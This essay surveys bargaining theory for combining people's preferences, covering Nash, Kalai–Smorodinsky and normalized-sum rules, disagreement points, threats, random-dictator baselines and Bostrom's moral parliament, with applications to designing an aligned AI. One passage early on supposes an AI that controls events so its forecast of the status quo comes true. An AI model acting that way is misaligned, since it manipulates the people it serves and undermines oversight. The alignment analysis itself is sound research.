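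In the comments, Cederborg objected that this person might be a fanatic who wants the AI to torture heretics. Davidad answered that the person drawn by lot would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world with "no superintelligence". Torturing heretics is not a Pareto improvement, because the heretics would be better off without the AI.

Elsewhere in his list, Davidad describes the status quo as the course the world takes if no powerful AI acts. He suggests penalizing an AI for departing from this course, but recognizes that the AI could then try to control events to make the forecast come true. To prevent this, he would leave the AI's model of human behaviour very uncertain, so that the best way to keep people close to their expected course is to leave them alone. A commenter asked how such an AI could do anything useful, since every action has small effects that spread. In *An Open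 Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier version of the plan, people receive reports on both the proposed policy and the status quo course before deciding whether to accept the policy.

Cederborg replied that requiring that nobody end up worse off than they are now can rule out every change. He imagines two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who is a heretic, so that each person in the world is a heretic to at least one of them. Each counts any improvement in a heretic's life as a loss. Any change that helps anybody then makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by their own standards, so no Pareto improvement exists. In a simpler version, one fanatic insists that a certain person be punished, and that person refuses. Cederborg expects at least one such pair to exist among billions of people.

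In a later exchange, another commenter answered that fanatics can be compensated. Nine heretics and one fanatic have twenty cakes to share, and the fanatic dislikes each cake that goes to a heretic as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 and loses 9, so he is still ahead by 2.

How far this answer goes depends on how much people mind each other's gains. Suppose a change improves Gregg's own circumstances by g units and Jeff's by j, and each man loses k units for every unit the other gains. Both are better off only if

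g > kj and j > kg

If k is less than 1, equal gains satisfy both conditions. If k is exactly 1, whatever pleases one man displeases the other equally, so nothing satisfies both. If k is greater than 1, both men approve only changes that hurt them both, because each enjoys the other's suffering more than he minds his own. A floor based on everything people care about would allow such changes. In Cederborg's strictest cases, the two sides can't agree even on these, because the fanatics accept no compensation and the victims refuse punishment whatever they are offered in return.

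Cederborg also argued that a fanatic can object to the AI itself, preferring no AI to one that decides the fate of the world and lets heretics go free, even if all it does is bake cakes. The other commenter accepted that this defeats the no-AI baseline and suggested using an AI that exists but does nothing as the baseline instead. Nobody could then object to the AI's existence, because it would exist either way. Cederborg answered that somebody might accept an idle AI because it decides nothing, but object as soon as it acted. The commenter found this objection much less convincing than the first.

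The commenter then suggested ignoring any wish to make others suffer. Cederborg pointed out that a demand about how somebody must live, or about who should be in charge, can block everything without mentioning suffering. He would instead give each person more influence over whether the AI adopts preferences about that person.

The objection is strong against a literal veto, but in his list davidad asks only for changes "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements. A few fanatics don't make that impossible, but somebody then has to decide whose objections to override, and putting zero at the no-AI course doesn't determine whose. If the AI kept to the strict rule and found no Pareto improvement, it would do nothing. Davidad thinks his approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing, although he thinks people could avoid this for some valuable tasks, such as building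 robots that install solar panels. Doing nothing would suit people content with the no-AI course, but not a patient who needs a cure only the AI could find.

The floor is also only as high as the outcome without AI. If that outcome would be a disaster, almost anything counts as an improvement, including treatment that nobody would accept today.

### The starting model as the fallback

Developers face a milder version of this problem when they train a language model for several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) reports that methods for combining different groups' preferences behave very differently depending on the rule they use. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), bargaining rules also need a fallback for each agent, which designers usually leave implicit. An obvious candidate for the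 fallback is the model as it was before this training.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses a fallback of this kind for models that make predictions about several groups of people, though not for language models. The disagreement point is the baseline model's performance for each group, and the upper anchor is the best that any model could do for that group alone. Each group's improvement is measured as a fraction of its range, and training maximizes the smallest fraction, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does. Suppose the baseline model's error rate is 10% for one group and 30% for another, and the lowest possible rates are 9% for the first and 10% for the second. One percentage point is then the first group's whole range but a twentieth of the second group's. Here too, the group that already does well under the status quo has the shorter range.

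Language-model training more often penalises departures from the starting model than treats its performance as a minimum. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) subtracts from every objective a penalty that grows as the new model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model. This discourages large changes but doesn't guarantee that the new model does at least as well as before on each objective. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the starting model to measure progress. It fine-tunes Mistral-7B, has GPT-4o compare the result with an earlier fine-tuned version, and reports strong results on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

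A training method can also set an explicit floor. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximizes one objective while keeping the others above adjustable minimum levels, and reports higher rewards than competing methods with models of 1.3 billion parameters. If a developer set the minimum levels at the starting model's scores, training would have to avoid making any secondary objective worse than it was at the start, at least as far as the scores can measure this.

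Some training methods update their zero at each step. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a language-model training algorithm that recalculates Nash bargaining weights before every update. For each objective m, it looks for a weight αₘ such that

αₘ × (the objective's estimated gain from this update) ≈ 1

The weight is therefore one divided by the gain, as in the Nash rule. The gain is measured from the model just before the update, so improvements from earlier steps don't count. The algorithm also caps the weights to keep the calculation stable, since an objective with a gain near zero would otherwise get a very large weight.

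*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which covers machine learning in general, uses a fixed fallback. The objectives first compete until they reach an equilibrium, which becomes the fallback. A second phase starts from that point and uses the Nash rule to look for improvements over it.

Developers who use a fixed starting model still have to choose which one. If an early round of fine-tuning has already made a model almost as harmless as it can be, measuring from that model gives harmlessness a short range and a large weight. Measuring from the model before that round gives harmlessness a longer range and a smaller weight, even though the developer can choose from the same final models.

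## Zero at the no-agreement outcome

A developer can pick which starting model to use as the fallback, but people who are bargaining have less choice, because each of them compares every offer with what will happen if they don't agree. With zero at this no-agreement outcome, a person's normalized utility is the share they get of the most they could gain by agreeing, and all three rules lead to plan C for Ana and Ben.

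Setting zero at the no-agreement outcome makes normalization part of bargaining theory. The zero then reflects the strength of each person's position, and a person with a better alternative to agreement is supposed to get more, whereas the zero on a worst-outcome scale is meant to give everyone an equal say.

### The disagreement point in Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky

Suppose two people can divide $100 however they like. If both get nothing when they disagree, they are in the same position, and Nash's symmetry condition gives them $50 each. If one would get $40 without an agreement, their positions differ, even though the possible divisions are the same. Subtracting what each would get without an agreement restores the symmetry. There is $60 to gain, and each person gets $30 of it, so the one who already had $40 ends up with $70 and the other with $30.

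When the possible agreements don't lie on a straight line, Nash's argument needs another step, which Nalebuff explains with a diagram in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*. He takes the agreement with the largest product of gains and rescales both people's utilities so that each gains 1/2 there. The line on which the two gains add up to 1 then touches the set of possible agreements at that point, and the rest of the set lies on or below it. If everything on or below the line were possible, the problem would be symmetrical and the solution would be 1/2 each. The real set is this larger set with only unchosen options removed, so its solution must be the same.

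Kalai and Smorodinsky keep this zero but replace the condition about removing options. In Nalebuff's version of their condition, new options can't make anyone worse off as long as the disagreement point and each person's best outcome stay the same. A person's best outcome is the best one the other person would accept. So if two people are dividing $100 and one person's fallback rises from $20 to $30, the most the other can get falls from $80 to $70.

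### The normalized sum as a bargaining rule

Peitler derives the normalized sum from the same starting point, with disagreement at 0 and each person's best outcome at 1. It is the only rule that meets six conditions:

- If lotteries become available, an outcome that was among the best without them is still among the best.
- If two outcomes are both among the best and lotteries are available, every lottery between them is among the best too.
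- No other possible outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
- Changing a person's unit of utility makes no difference.
- If swapping the people leaves the problem unchanged, it also leaves the set of best outcomes unchanged.
- Removing options makes no difference as long as one of the best outcomes remains and nobody's highest possible utility changes.

The first two conditions come from the standard theory of choice under risk, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both break the first one.

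For two people, the proof starts with a problem whose only efficient outcomes are (1, x) and (x, 1), where x is between 0 and 1. Swapping the people changes nothing, so both outcomes are among the best. If we allow lotteries, both stay among the best, and so does every lottery between them. These lotteries are exactly the outcomes whose utilities add to 1 + x. Any other two-person problem on the same scale fits inside one of these problems with lotteries, with x chosen so that the two just touch. Removing the extra options then leaves the outcomes with the largest sum as the best.

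Peitler's theorem assumes that no outcome is worse for anyone than disagreement.

Peitler tests how much a coin toss is worth by imagining a device that destroys an indivisible item with probability c and otherwise gives it to one of two people with equal chances. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both prefer this device to giving the item to one person, even if c is 99%, while the normalized sum never does. This preference is a serious problem for the two rules, but only when the item can't be shared and the winner can't compensate the loser. If the winner could pay the loser, both could gain without a lottery.

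In an even simpler case, two people divide a dollar and value every cent equally. The normalized sum is then the same for every division that leaves nothing over, including one that gives everything to one person. Peitler treats the choice among these divisions as tie-breaking, but dividing a fixed amount is one of the most common bargaining problems, and the rule only excludes divisions that waste some of the money.

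Peitler also designs a negotiation that leads to the largest normalized sum. Each person proposes an outcome and claims how much it is worth to each participant on the scale from 0 to 1. If everyone makes the same proposal, it goes through. If there are two proposals whose claimed values add up to different totals, each person in turn can accept the one with the higher total or take a gamble instead. The value claimed for them is their chance of choosing any outcome they like, and otherwise there is no agreement. If someone claimed that plan C was worth 0.9 to Ana, she would take the gamble, because plan C is really worth only 0.72 to her.

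An AI could offer Ana this gamble, but Peitler assumes that people already know each other's utilities. The proof also requires, for each person, an outcome that is best for them and no better than disagreement for anyone else. Ana and Ben's plans don't include such an outcome.

### Gains from the bottom or sacrifices from the top

Nalebuff, an economist at Yale, once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split the $5 million they would save by buying ingredients together. The larger company asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to gain the same utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up $4 million. The larger company's argument equalizes the two sides' gains over the no-agreement outcome, while the reply equalizes what each side gives up from its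 ideal result.

When the possible agreements lie on a straight line, Nash's conditions give the same answer from both ends. Nalebuff shows with a serving of broccoli that this fails in other cases. Bea wants the whole serving and Abe wants only two thirds of it. Up to that point, each values every bite equally, and both get nothing if they disagree. If we put both people's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the rules give these results:

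| Rule | Abe's share of the serving | Abe's utility | Bea's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized sum | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Nash's conditions applied to gains | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2/5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nash's conditions applied to sacrifices | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Applying Nash's conditions to gains means treating Abe as if he wanted the whole serving. He and Bea would then get half each, and half is still possible when he wants less, so the split stays equal. Nalebuff finds this unsettling because Abe gets credit for giving up broccoli he doesn't want. Applying the conditions to sacrifices means using imaginary options that Abe would reject immediately because they are worse for him than no agreement.

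The normalized sum and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule each give the same result whether we measure gains from disagreement or sacrifices from the best outcome. With everyone's range set to 1, the largest total gain is also the smallest total sacrifice, and equal gains mean equal sacrifices. Nalebuff therefore weakens Nash's condition about removing options, so that it applies only when nobody gets less than at disagreement and everyone's best outcome stays the same. Any rule that meets the weakened conditions and gives the same result for gains and sacrifices must choose a point between the two rules' solutions, which would give Abe between 2/5 and 2/3 of the serving.

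Experiments don't settle whether people prefer equal gains or equal sacrifices. Nalebuff reports that when Nydegger and Owen had pairs of people divide tokens worth more to one person than to the other, the results were closer to equal sacrifices. In a game studied by Roth and Malouf, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains.

The two ends differ in that everyone gains zero if the talks fail, whereas zero sacrifice for everyone is usually impossible. Nalebuff uses the same fact to answer Arrow's complaint that an option nobody would choose can change the result. The disagreement point matters even if everyone prefers some agreement to it, because it is what people will get if they refuse. Ana's −900 outcome on the worst-outcome scale has no such connection with her choice.

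### Where the fallback comes from

We have to predict what people would do without an agreement, and different predictions give different splits. Suppose a supplier and a retailer can earn 100 by working together. Their utility is transferable, which means they can pass it to each other one for one, as they could with money if both valued every dollar equally. Each would earn 20 alone. The supplier could also sue the retailer, which would lower the supplier's utility by 5 and the retailer's by 30.

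With transferable utility, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both give the parties equal gains over their fallbacks, d₁ and d₂. If the total is T, party 1 gets

x₁ = (T + d₁ − d₂)/2

and party 2 gets the rest. There are three common ways to define the fallback:

| Fallback | Supplier's fallback | Retailer's fallback | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, where each does what is best for itself once talks have failed | 20 | 20 | 50 to 50 |
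| Chosen threat, where the supplier commits itself to suing | 15 | −10 | 62.5 to 37.5 |
| Security level, the most each can guarantee itself whatever the other does | 20 | −10 | 65 to 35 |

No single outcome gives both parties their security levels, because the supplier earns 20 only if it doesn't sue, and the retailer falls to −10 only if the supplier sues.

The threat lowers the supplier's own fallback by 5 but raises its share by 12.5. Only the difference d₁ − d₂ affects the split, so a threat helps the side making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. But once the talks have failed, suing would only leave the supplier 5 worse off, so the retailer may not believe the threat. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash avoids this problem by assuming that threats are binding. Each side first commits to a threat and then states its demand, and if the demands are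 incompatible, both sides must carry out their threats. A supplier could try to make its threat binding by handing the decision to an automated system that sues whenever the talks fail.

If the retailer can do the same damage at the same cost, both sides will threaten to sue. The fallback becomes (−15, −15) and the split returns to 50 to 50, but they would now lose a combined 130 if they failed to agree, instead of 60.

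In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013), Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai argue that the main solutions with variable threats coincide for two players with transferable utility. Each player gets half of the largest possible total, plus or minus an amount that depends on who would win a contest over the difference in their payoffs. When only the supplier can sue, the supplier gets 50 + 12.5 = 62.5. The approach is hard to extend beyond two players. Rachmilevitch showed that Kalai and Kalai's conditions then contradict each other if we add a mild condition about players who make no difference to the game.

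When utility isn't transferable, the parties also need an exchange rate between their utilities to judge whether a threat is worth the harm it would do to the party making it. That rate depends on the final agreement, which in turn depends on the threats, so we have to solve for the threats and the agreement together.

### Threats and the worst-outcome scale

Suppose Ben could commit to bringing about Ana's worst outcome if the talks failed. The disagreement point would move from (10, 0) to (−900, −10), and all three rules would select plan B, his favourite, instead of plan C. Ana could also threaten Ben's worst outcome, at (0, −20), but if hers were the only threat, all three rules would still select C. Ben's threat works because failure would hurt Ana far more than it would hurt him.

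A much milder threat would be enough for plan B to win. If Ben's fallback stays at 0, the normalized sum switches to plan B once Ana's fallback drops below −40, the Nash rule at −65, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule at −140.

The worst-outcome scale puts the two zeros at −900 and −20. No outcome on the list has both of these utilities, so using this scale is like bargaining under a threat that nobody could carry out.

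The no-agreement anchor protects Ana only while nobody can credibly threaten her with something terrible, and that could change if people gain more power to hurt each other. If Ana and Ben each had an AI that could bring about the other's worst outcome, and both carried out their threats at once when talks failed, the result could be close to (−900, −20). The two anchors would then give nearly the same scale, and Ana would lose influence under either because she has more to fear. Under the worst-outcome anchor, she loses influence even without a credible threat, as long as the AI could bring about her worst outcome.

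A status quo that is fixed before anyone makes a threat doesn't have this problem. Ana's would stay at 60 whatever Ben said. But if Ben can make things worse for her, a promise that she will get at least 60 may be worth little unless somebody enforces it.

Some decisions have no disagreement point. If an AI will act whether or not people agree, its designers have to imagine a fallback, such as a world without the AI or a decision by a randomly chosen person.

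### Should a threat earn anything?

The philosopher John Rawls thought bargaining theory has the wrong starting point. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he discusses R. B. Braithwaite's example of a pianist and a trumpeter who live within earshot of each other and must divide the evenings between them. The trumpeter would rather they both played at once than neither played, while the pianist would prefer silence. Braithwaite's solution gives the trumpeter 27 evenings for every 16 the pianist gets. The pianist gets fewer because the pianist minds the noise more, just as Ana loses influence because she dreads her worst outcome more. Rawls replies that dividing things according to threat advantage is not a conception of justice, because it lacks a morally acceptable starting point.

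Amartya Sen's objection in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) applies even when nobody makes a threat. Workers who will starve without a job may agree to terrible wages, and a bargaining solution may predict this correctly, but that doesn't make the wages desirable. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 100 together and each has a fallback of 20. If they split the gains over their fallbacks equally, each gets 50. If the worker's savings run out and their fallback drops to −40, the same rule gives the worker 20 and the employer 80. The worker gets less when they need it most, even though the employer did nothing to worsen their fallback.

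The usual argument for putting zero at the disagreement point is that people won't keep an agreement if they can do better without it. This is a good reason to give each side at least what it would get without a deal, but a weaker reason to measure gains from that point. If an arbitrator gives the supplier and the retailer 50 each, the supplier still gets 30 more than it would earn alone. It has a reason to refuse only if it expects refusal to win it a better offer. If it committed to suing unless it got 62.5, it would have such a reason, and the equal split might fail. An arbitrator who wants a deal on any terms has to take that threat seriously, while one who wants a fair deal can check that both sides gain and otherwise ignore it.

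The philosopher David Gauthier tried to exclude coercion from bargaining. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), people bargain from the position they would have if nobody had improved their own situation by making someone else's worse. Suing the retailer just to get a better deal would break this condition, so the fallback would return to (20, 20). Besides appealing to fairness, Gauthier tells a story about masters who free their slaves because coercion is expensive and they expect the slaves to go on serving willingly. The freed slaves have no reason to do so, since the arrangement only made sense under coercion.

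This argument is weakest when coercion takes few resources, because a master whose machines could enforce obedience with almost no effort would save little by giving up coercion. Gauthier also needs a way to tell harm from the use of a right. If the retailer had copied the supplier's patented design, the lawsuit would recover a loss instead of inflicting one, so the parties would have to settle who owns what before they could start to bargain. The condition also doesn't help Sen's worker, because the employer hasn't made anyone worse off. Protecting this worker requires a floor based on need, or a different zero.

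### Solutions that resist threats

A rule could also make threats unprofitable. The simplest way is to count only what each side would do if it had nothing to gain from influencing the bargain. The supplier wouldn't sue in that case, so the fallback stays at (20, 20). The solution with variable threats rewards harming others to improve one's bargaining position. A writer called Diffractor proposed the ROSE value on LessWrong in 2022, also to remove that reward.

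These rules assume that both sides accept them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), considers what to do when the other side doesn't. His answer is to accept an unfair offer only some of the time, so that making it doesn't pay. Suppose the retailer thinks 50 to 50 is fair, but the supplier demands 62.5 and will sue if refused. If the retailer accepts with probability p, the supplier expects

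62.5p + 15(1 − p)

This is less than 50 when p is below about 0.74. At p = 0.73, the supplier expects 49.7, so it would do slightly better by asking for the fair split.

If the supplier makes the demand anyway, the retailer can expect only about 24.7 under this policy, compared with 37.5 if it always gave in. The policy therefore makes sense only if it discourages enough demands, which requires the supplier to know about it and believe it. When the threatened outcome is as bad as Ana's, even a small chance of refusing may be too dangerous.

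### How far fallbacks move real bargains

The formula for transferable utility predicts that a person's share will rise by 0.5 if their own fallback rises by 1, and fall by 0.5 if the other person's fallback rises by 1. The sizes of the two effects add up to 1. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) tested this prediction with 176 people at the University of Aberdeen.

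Pairs bargained over £10. Before each round, both people spent five minutes using a key to convert the letters of words into numbers. Each finished word added 15 pence to that person's fallback, the amount they would receive if the pair didn't agree. One person in each pair usually got shorter words, so the fallbacks were rarely equal. Both people then saw both fallbacks. In some pairs, each person made one demand at the same time, and both received their fallbacks if the demands totalled more than £10. The other pairs had two minutes to exchange offers.

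On average across all the agreements, an extra £1 of fallback raised a person's own share by 26 pence, and an extra £1 for the other person lowered it by 29 pence. The prediction was 50 pence in each case. The combined effect depended on how people bargained and on whether one of them had a fallback of more than £5:

| | Simultaneous demands | Two minutes of offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above £5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
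| One fallback above £5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the 0.87 is statistically compatible with the predicted 1. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute much of the shortfall to the attraction of an equal split. When neither fallback was above £5, about half of the agreements were for exactly £5 each. When one person's fallback was above £5, an equal split would have left that person with less money than no agreement, and only 5% to 8% of agreements were equal splits. Equal splits were also a safe choice for people who had to make their demands without knowing the other person's, which may explain the low figure of 0.25.

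*Lost in Translation?* (Feldman 2006) discusses two alternatives to equal gains. One is to split everything equally and ignore the fallbacks. Two people with fallbacks of $10 and $30 would then each get $50 of $100, whereas equal gains would give them $40 and $60. The other is to divide in proportion to the fallbacks. To make ratios meaningful, Feldman adds a separate zero for each person, the utility of receiving nothing. Two people with fallbacks of $10 and $20 would then get $30 and $60 of $90, whereas equal gains would give them $40 and $50.

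The Aberdeen results lie between the equal split and equal gains. Among the pairs who exchanged offers, the average fallbacks were about £4.30 and £2.60. Equal gains would give the person with the higher fallback about £5.90, and a proportional division would give them about £6.20. When pairs reached agreement, that person got £5.60 on average.

Earlier experiments found even less response to fallbacks in some settings. When Hoffman and Spitzer (1982) studied face-to-face bargaining, many pairs split the money equally even though one person could have had far more by refusing. Anbarci and Feltovich suggest that the lack of anonymity may have contributed. In a 2013 experiment, they assigned fallbacks at random, between 5% and 45% of the total. The combined effect was about 0.4 with simultaneous demands and 0.6 with an exchange of offers.

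People in the Aberdeen experiment earned their fallbacks by working, and nobody could lower the other person's on purpose, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a threat. The combined effects in the two experiments were similar when neither fallback was above half of the total, which suggests that earning a fallback did little to make people respect it more. Feltovich later ran an experiment that compared earned and assigned fallbacks directly, and found that fallbacks had a slightly but significantly larger effect when people had earned them.

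## A random person's choice as the fallback

The pairs in the Aberdeen experiment knew exactly what they would get if they didn't agree. When an AI combines people's wishes, those people may have no such fallback, because the AI may act whether or not they agree. Its designers then have to invent a fallback. One proposal is to use what would happen if a randomly chosen person decided everything.

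This works well for Ana and Ben. Each would choose their own favourite, so the fallback is an equal chance of plan A and plan B, worth 70 to each of them. Only plan C, at 75, gives both more than that, and all three rules choose it. The −900 outcome has no effect because neither would pick it, and nobody has to forecast how failed talks would end.

### Bostrom's parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this kind of lottery for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain, then vote. If they expected the option with the most votes to win, a bloc with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore has them believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being carried out. The person actually does whatever got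 the most votes, so the outcome is never left to chance.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give two reasons for the imagined lottery. A minority always has some chance of getting its way, and even a large majority has a reason to look for compromises, because every vote it fails to win over adds to the chance of an outcome it may hate. They don't want to call the method "random dictator", since the delegates bargain first and the winning ballot may be for a compromise. But a delegate who gets no good offer can still vote for their own favourite and hope that ballot is drawn, so the lottery sets the least they will accept in bargaining as well as the zero on the utility scale.

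In one of Newberry and Ord's examples, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare, and for them the pie is best and the curry worst. The other sixty object to the pie, and ten of them also object strongly to the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. But the forty have no reason to agree to their worst option when they believe that voting for the pie gives them a 40% chance of getting it. The curry could still win the actual count by 60 to 40 if all the others voted for it, but it wouldn't be a compromise that everyone preferred to the lottery.

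Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later applied Bostrom's parliament to combining the wishes of different people. It describes Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, as far as their wishes then agreed. It uses the parliament to explain why this need not be a majority vote. A small group that cares deeply about animals could spend most of its influence on protecting them, and would probably succeed, because few other people would strongly want to hurt animals in a world with such an AI.

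### Bargaining between moral theories

Bostrom left the parliament's rules vague. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make one version precise by dropping the vote and letting the theories bargain under the Nash rule. If pᵢ is the probability of theory i and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point, the rule chooses the option with the largest

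(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

A theory with a higher probability has a larger exponent, so it has more influence on the result. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

The disagreement point is harder to settle. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three candidates: the worst available utility for each theory, a random dictator (one theory, drawn according to the theories' probabilities, makes the choice), and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They don't think any of these is clearly right.

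Suppose there are only two options, the two theories disagree about which is better, and lotteries between the options are allowed. If zero is set at each theory's worst option, the Nash rule selects the random dictator lottery, which gives each theory's favourite a chance equal to that theory's probability. If that lottery is instead the fallback, bargaining cannot change the outcome, because any change that helps one theory hurts the other.

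Bargaining achieves something only when there is a third option or when several decisions can be traded against each other. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a fixed sum either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to homeless people. Her two theories are equally probable. One cares a great deal about the money and only slightly prefers killing the one. The other cares a great deal about not killing and only slightly prefers helping the homeless. If she takes the decisions separately, the rule tells her to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she can let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk:

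| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

A random dictator would pick one of the two outcomes worth 10 to one theory and −10 to the other, so the fallback is worth 0 on average to each theory. The compromise is worth 9 to each. But the answer depends on how many decisions we put into one negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash rule, because nobody can negotiate a whole lifetime's decisions at once.

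The lottery does better than a worst-outcome zero when somebody adds an option that nobody should want. In another of their examples, Abdullah is choosing between grant proposals and is unsure whether to accept a theory that counts all animals or one that counts only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities are worth 10 to both theories. Leaflets promoting veganism are worth 20 to the all-animals theory and 0 to the humans-only theory, and a disease eradication project is worth 15 and 9 respectively. Adding a cruel experiment on rats, worth −50 to the all-animals theory and 0 to the humans-only theory, moves the all-animals theory's worst-outcome zero from 10 to −50. If the theories are equally probable, the lottery picks the leaflets or the cash with equal chance, so the fallback is worth 15 on average to the all-animals theory and 5 to the humans-only theory, with or without the rat proposal.

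The lottery isn't always well defined. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, a dictator may be indifferent between several best options that other people value differently. Someone who cares only about their own comfort could equally well leave everybody else rich or starving. To calculate the fallback, we would have to decide which option the selfish dictator would choose, and for the others this could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

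### Armstrong's random-dictator scale

Armstrong also proposed using the lottery as the zero of a normalized sum. He wanted to repair mean-max, which runs from the average policy to the best one, because the average includes policies that nobody would ever consider. He therefore replaced it with the favourite policy of a theory drawn at random. If xⱼ is the favourite of person j, who is drawn with probability pⱼ, then person i's zero is

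aᵢ = p₁uᵢ(x₁) + … + pₙuᵢ(xₙ)

and the AI maximizes

p₁u₁(x)/(b₁ − a₁) + … + pₙuₙ(x)/(bₙ − aₙ)

Listing plan B twice no longer changes anything, because Ben is still drawn half the time and still gets plan B.

The denominator is zero if the lottery already gives someone their best outcome, which happens only when every possible dictator would choose something that is best for that person. Armstrong would then choose among that person's best outcomes based on the others' preferences.

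A commenter worried that a random dictator never picks an option that is everyone's second choice. Armstrong replied that the lottery has this fault but the scale doesn't. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth c, and get 0 from everything else. Everyone's zero is 0.1 and their range is 0.9, so the weights are equal. Across the ten people, each favourite totals 1 and the second choice totals 10c, so the second choice wins if c is more than 0.1.

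Armstrong was less sure about a problem he called double counting. Suppose he gives one theory a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each gets 1 from its own favourite option and 0 from the other's. The lottery already gives the first theory 0.9, so its range is only 0.1, while the second theory's range is 0.9. Dividing each probability by the range gives the first theory a weight of 9 and the second about 0.11. The first theory is nine times as probable as the second but counts 81 times as much. The same thing happens if ten theories are equally probable and nine of them agree.

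Armstrong considered using the square roots of the probabilities. With two theories, this brings the ratio back down to 9 if we use the square roots in both the lottery and the sum. But if we split the first theory into nine equally probable theories that agree with one another, all ten square roots are the same and the ratio is 81 again. A trivial difference between nearly identical theories could then decide whether the majority counts 9 times as much or 81 times. Armstrong saw that the obvious repairs have jumps like this, and said he did not know how serious the original problem was.

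The scale is also open to manipulation. A random dictator has no reason to lie, because their choice only matters if they are drawn. Another commenter noticed that they do have a reason once the lottery is used only to set the zero. Suppose Ben announces that, as dictator, he would bring about Ana's worst outcome. Her zero falls from 70 to −400, and her range grows from 30 to 500. His own range grows only from 30 to 85, so one of her units now counts for only 0.17 of one of his, and plan B wins. This is a strategic threat, like the supplier's lawsuit, but Ana's zero would fall just as far if Ben really wanted to hurt her.

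### One person in a hundred

In 2023, Cederborg objected to the parliament with an example in which a few fanatics regard everybody else as heretics and sincerely believe that an AI ought to hurt heretics as much as it can. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment unless they get a better offer. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes carry a real chance of winning, so they look for something the fanatics would prefer to a small chance of the maximum. A certain but lesser punishment would do, and the heretics' delegates will vote for it if it is better for the heretics than the small chance of the maximum.

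The lesser punishment can still be extreme. Cederborg imagines that for every heretic the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds that the heretic cares about as much as possible, and torments each of them for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics would agree to this as long as the AI could think of something far worse. In another version, the majority splits because half of the heretics are willing to convert and escape punishment by voting to punish the other half.

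Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note added to the Arbital page. He supposes that 1% of people would sincerely create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. That 1% could then "steal the entire future", because everyone else would rather give it to them than let a randomly chosen person decide. He calls this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that people who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, are not smart enough to implement his proposal.

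Whether they would get the entire future depends on the bargaining rule. Take 100 people, 99 of whom want the same thing. If any of the 99 decides, all 99 get 1 and the last person gets 0. If he decides, he gets 1 and creates a hell worth −100 to each of the others. The lottery is therefore worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the 99, and 0.01 to him. Instead of drawing lots, they could agree that he gets a share s of the world's resources and uses it harmlessly. That would give him s and each of the others 1 − s.

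The hater accepts any share of at least 1%. The others accept any share for him, because even if he took everything they would be at 0, which is better than the lottery's −0.01. So any share from 1% to Yudkowsky's "entire future" is a possible agreement. The hater would get everything if he could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and 1% if the other 99 could make it. If he would have left the others at 0 as dictator, the lottery would have been worth 0.99 to each of them, and 1% would have been the only share acceptable to everyone.

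The report's three rules divide the range differently. The table shows how his share depends on the ratio of hell's badness to heaven's goodness. The first column shows his share if he is harmless.

| Rule | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1% | 2% | 11% | 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Normalized sum, with the lottery as a floor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
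| Normalized sum, no floor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

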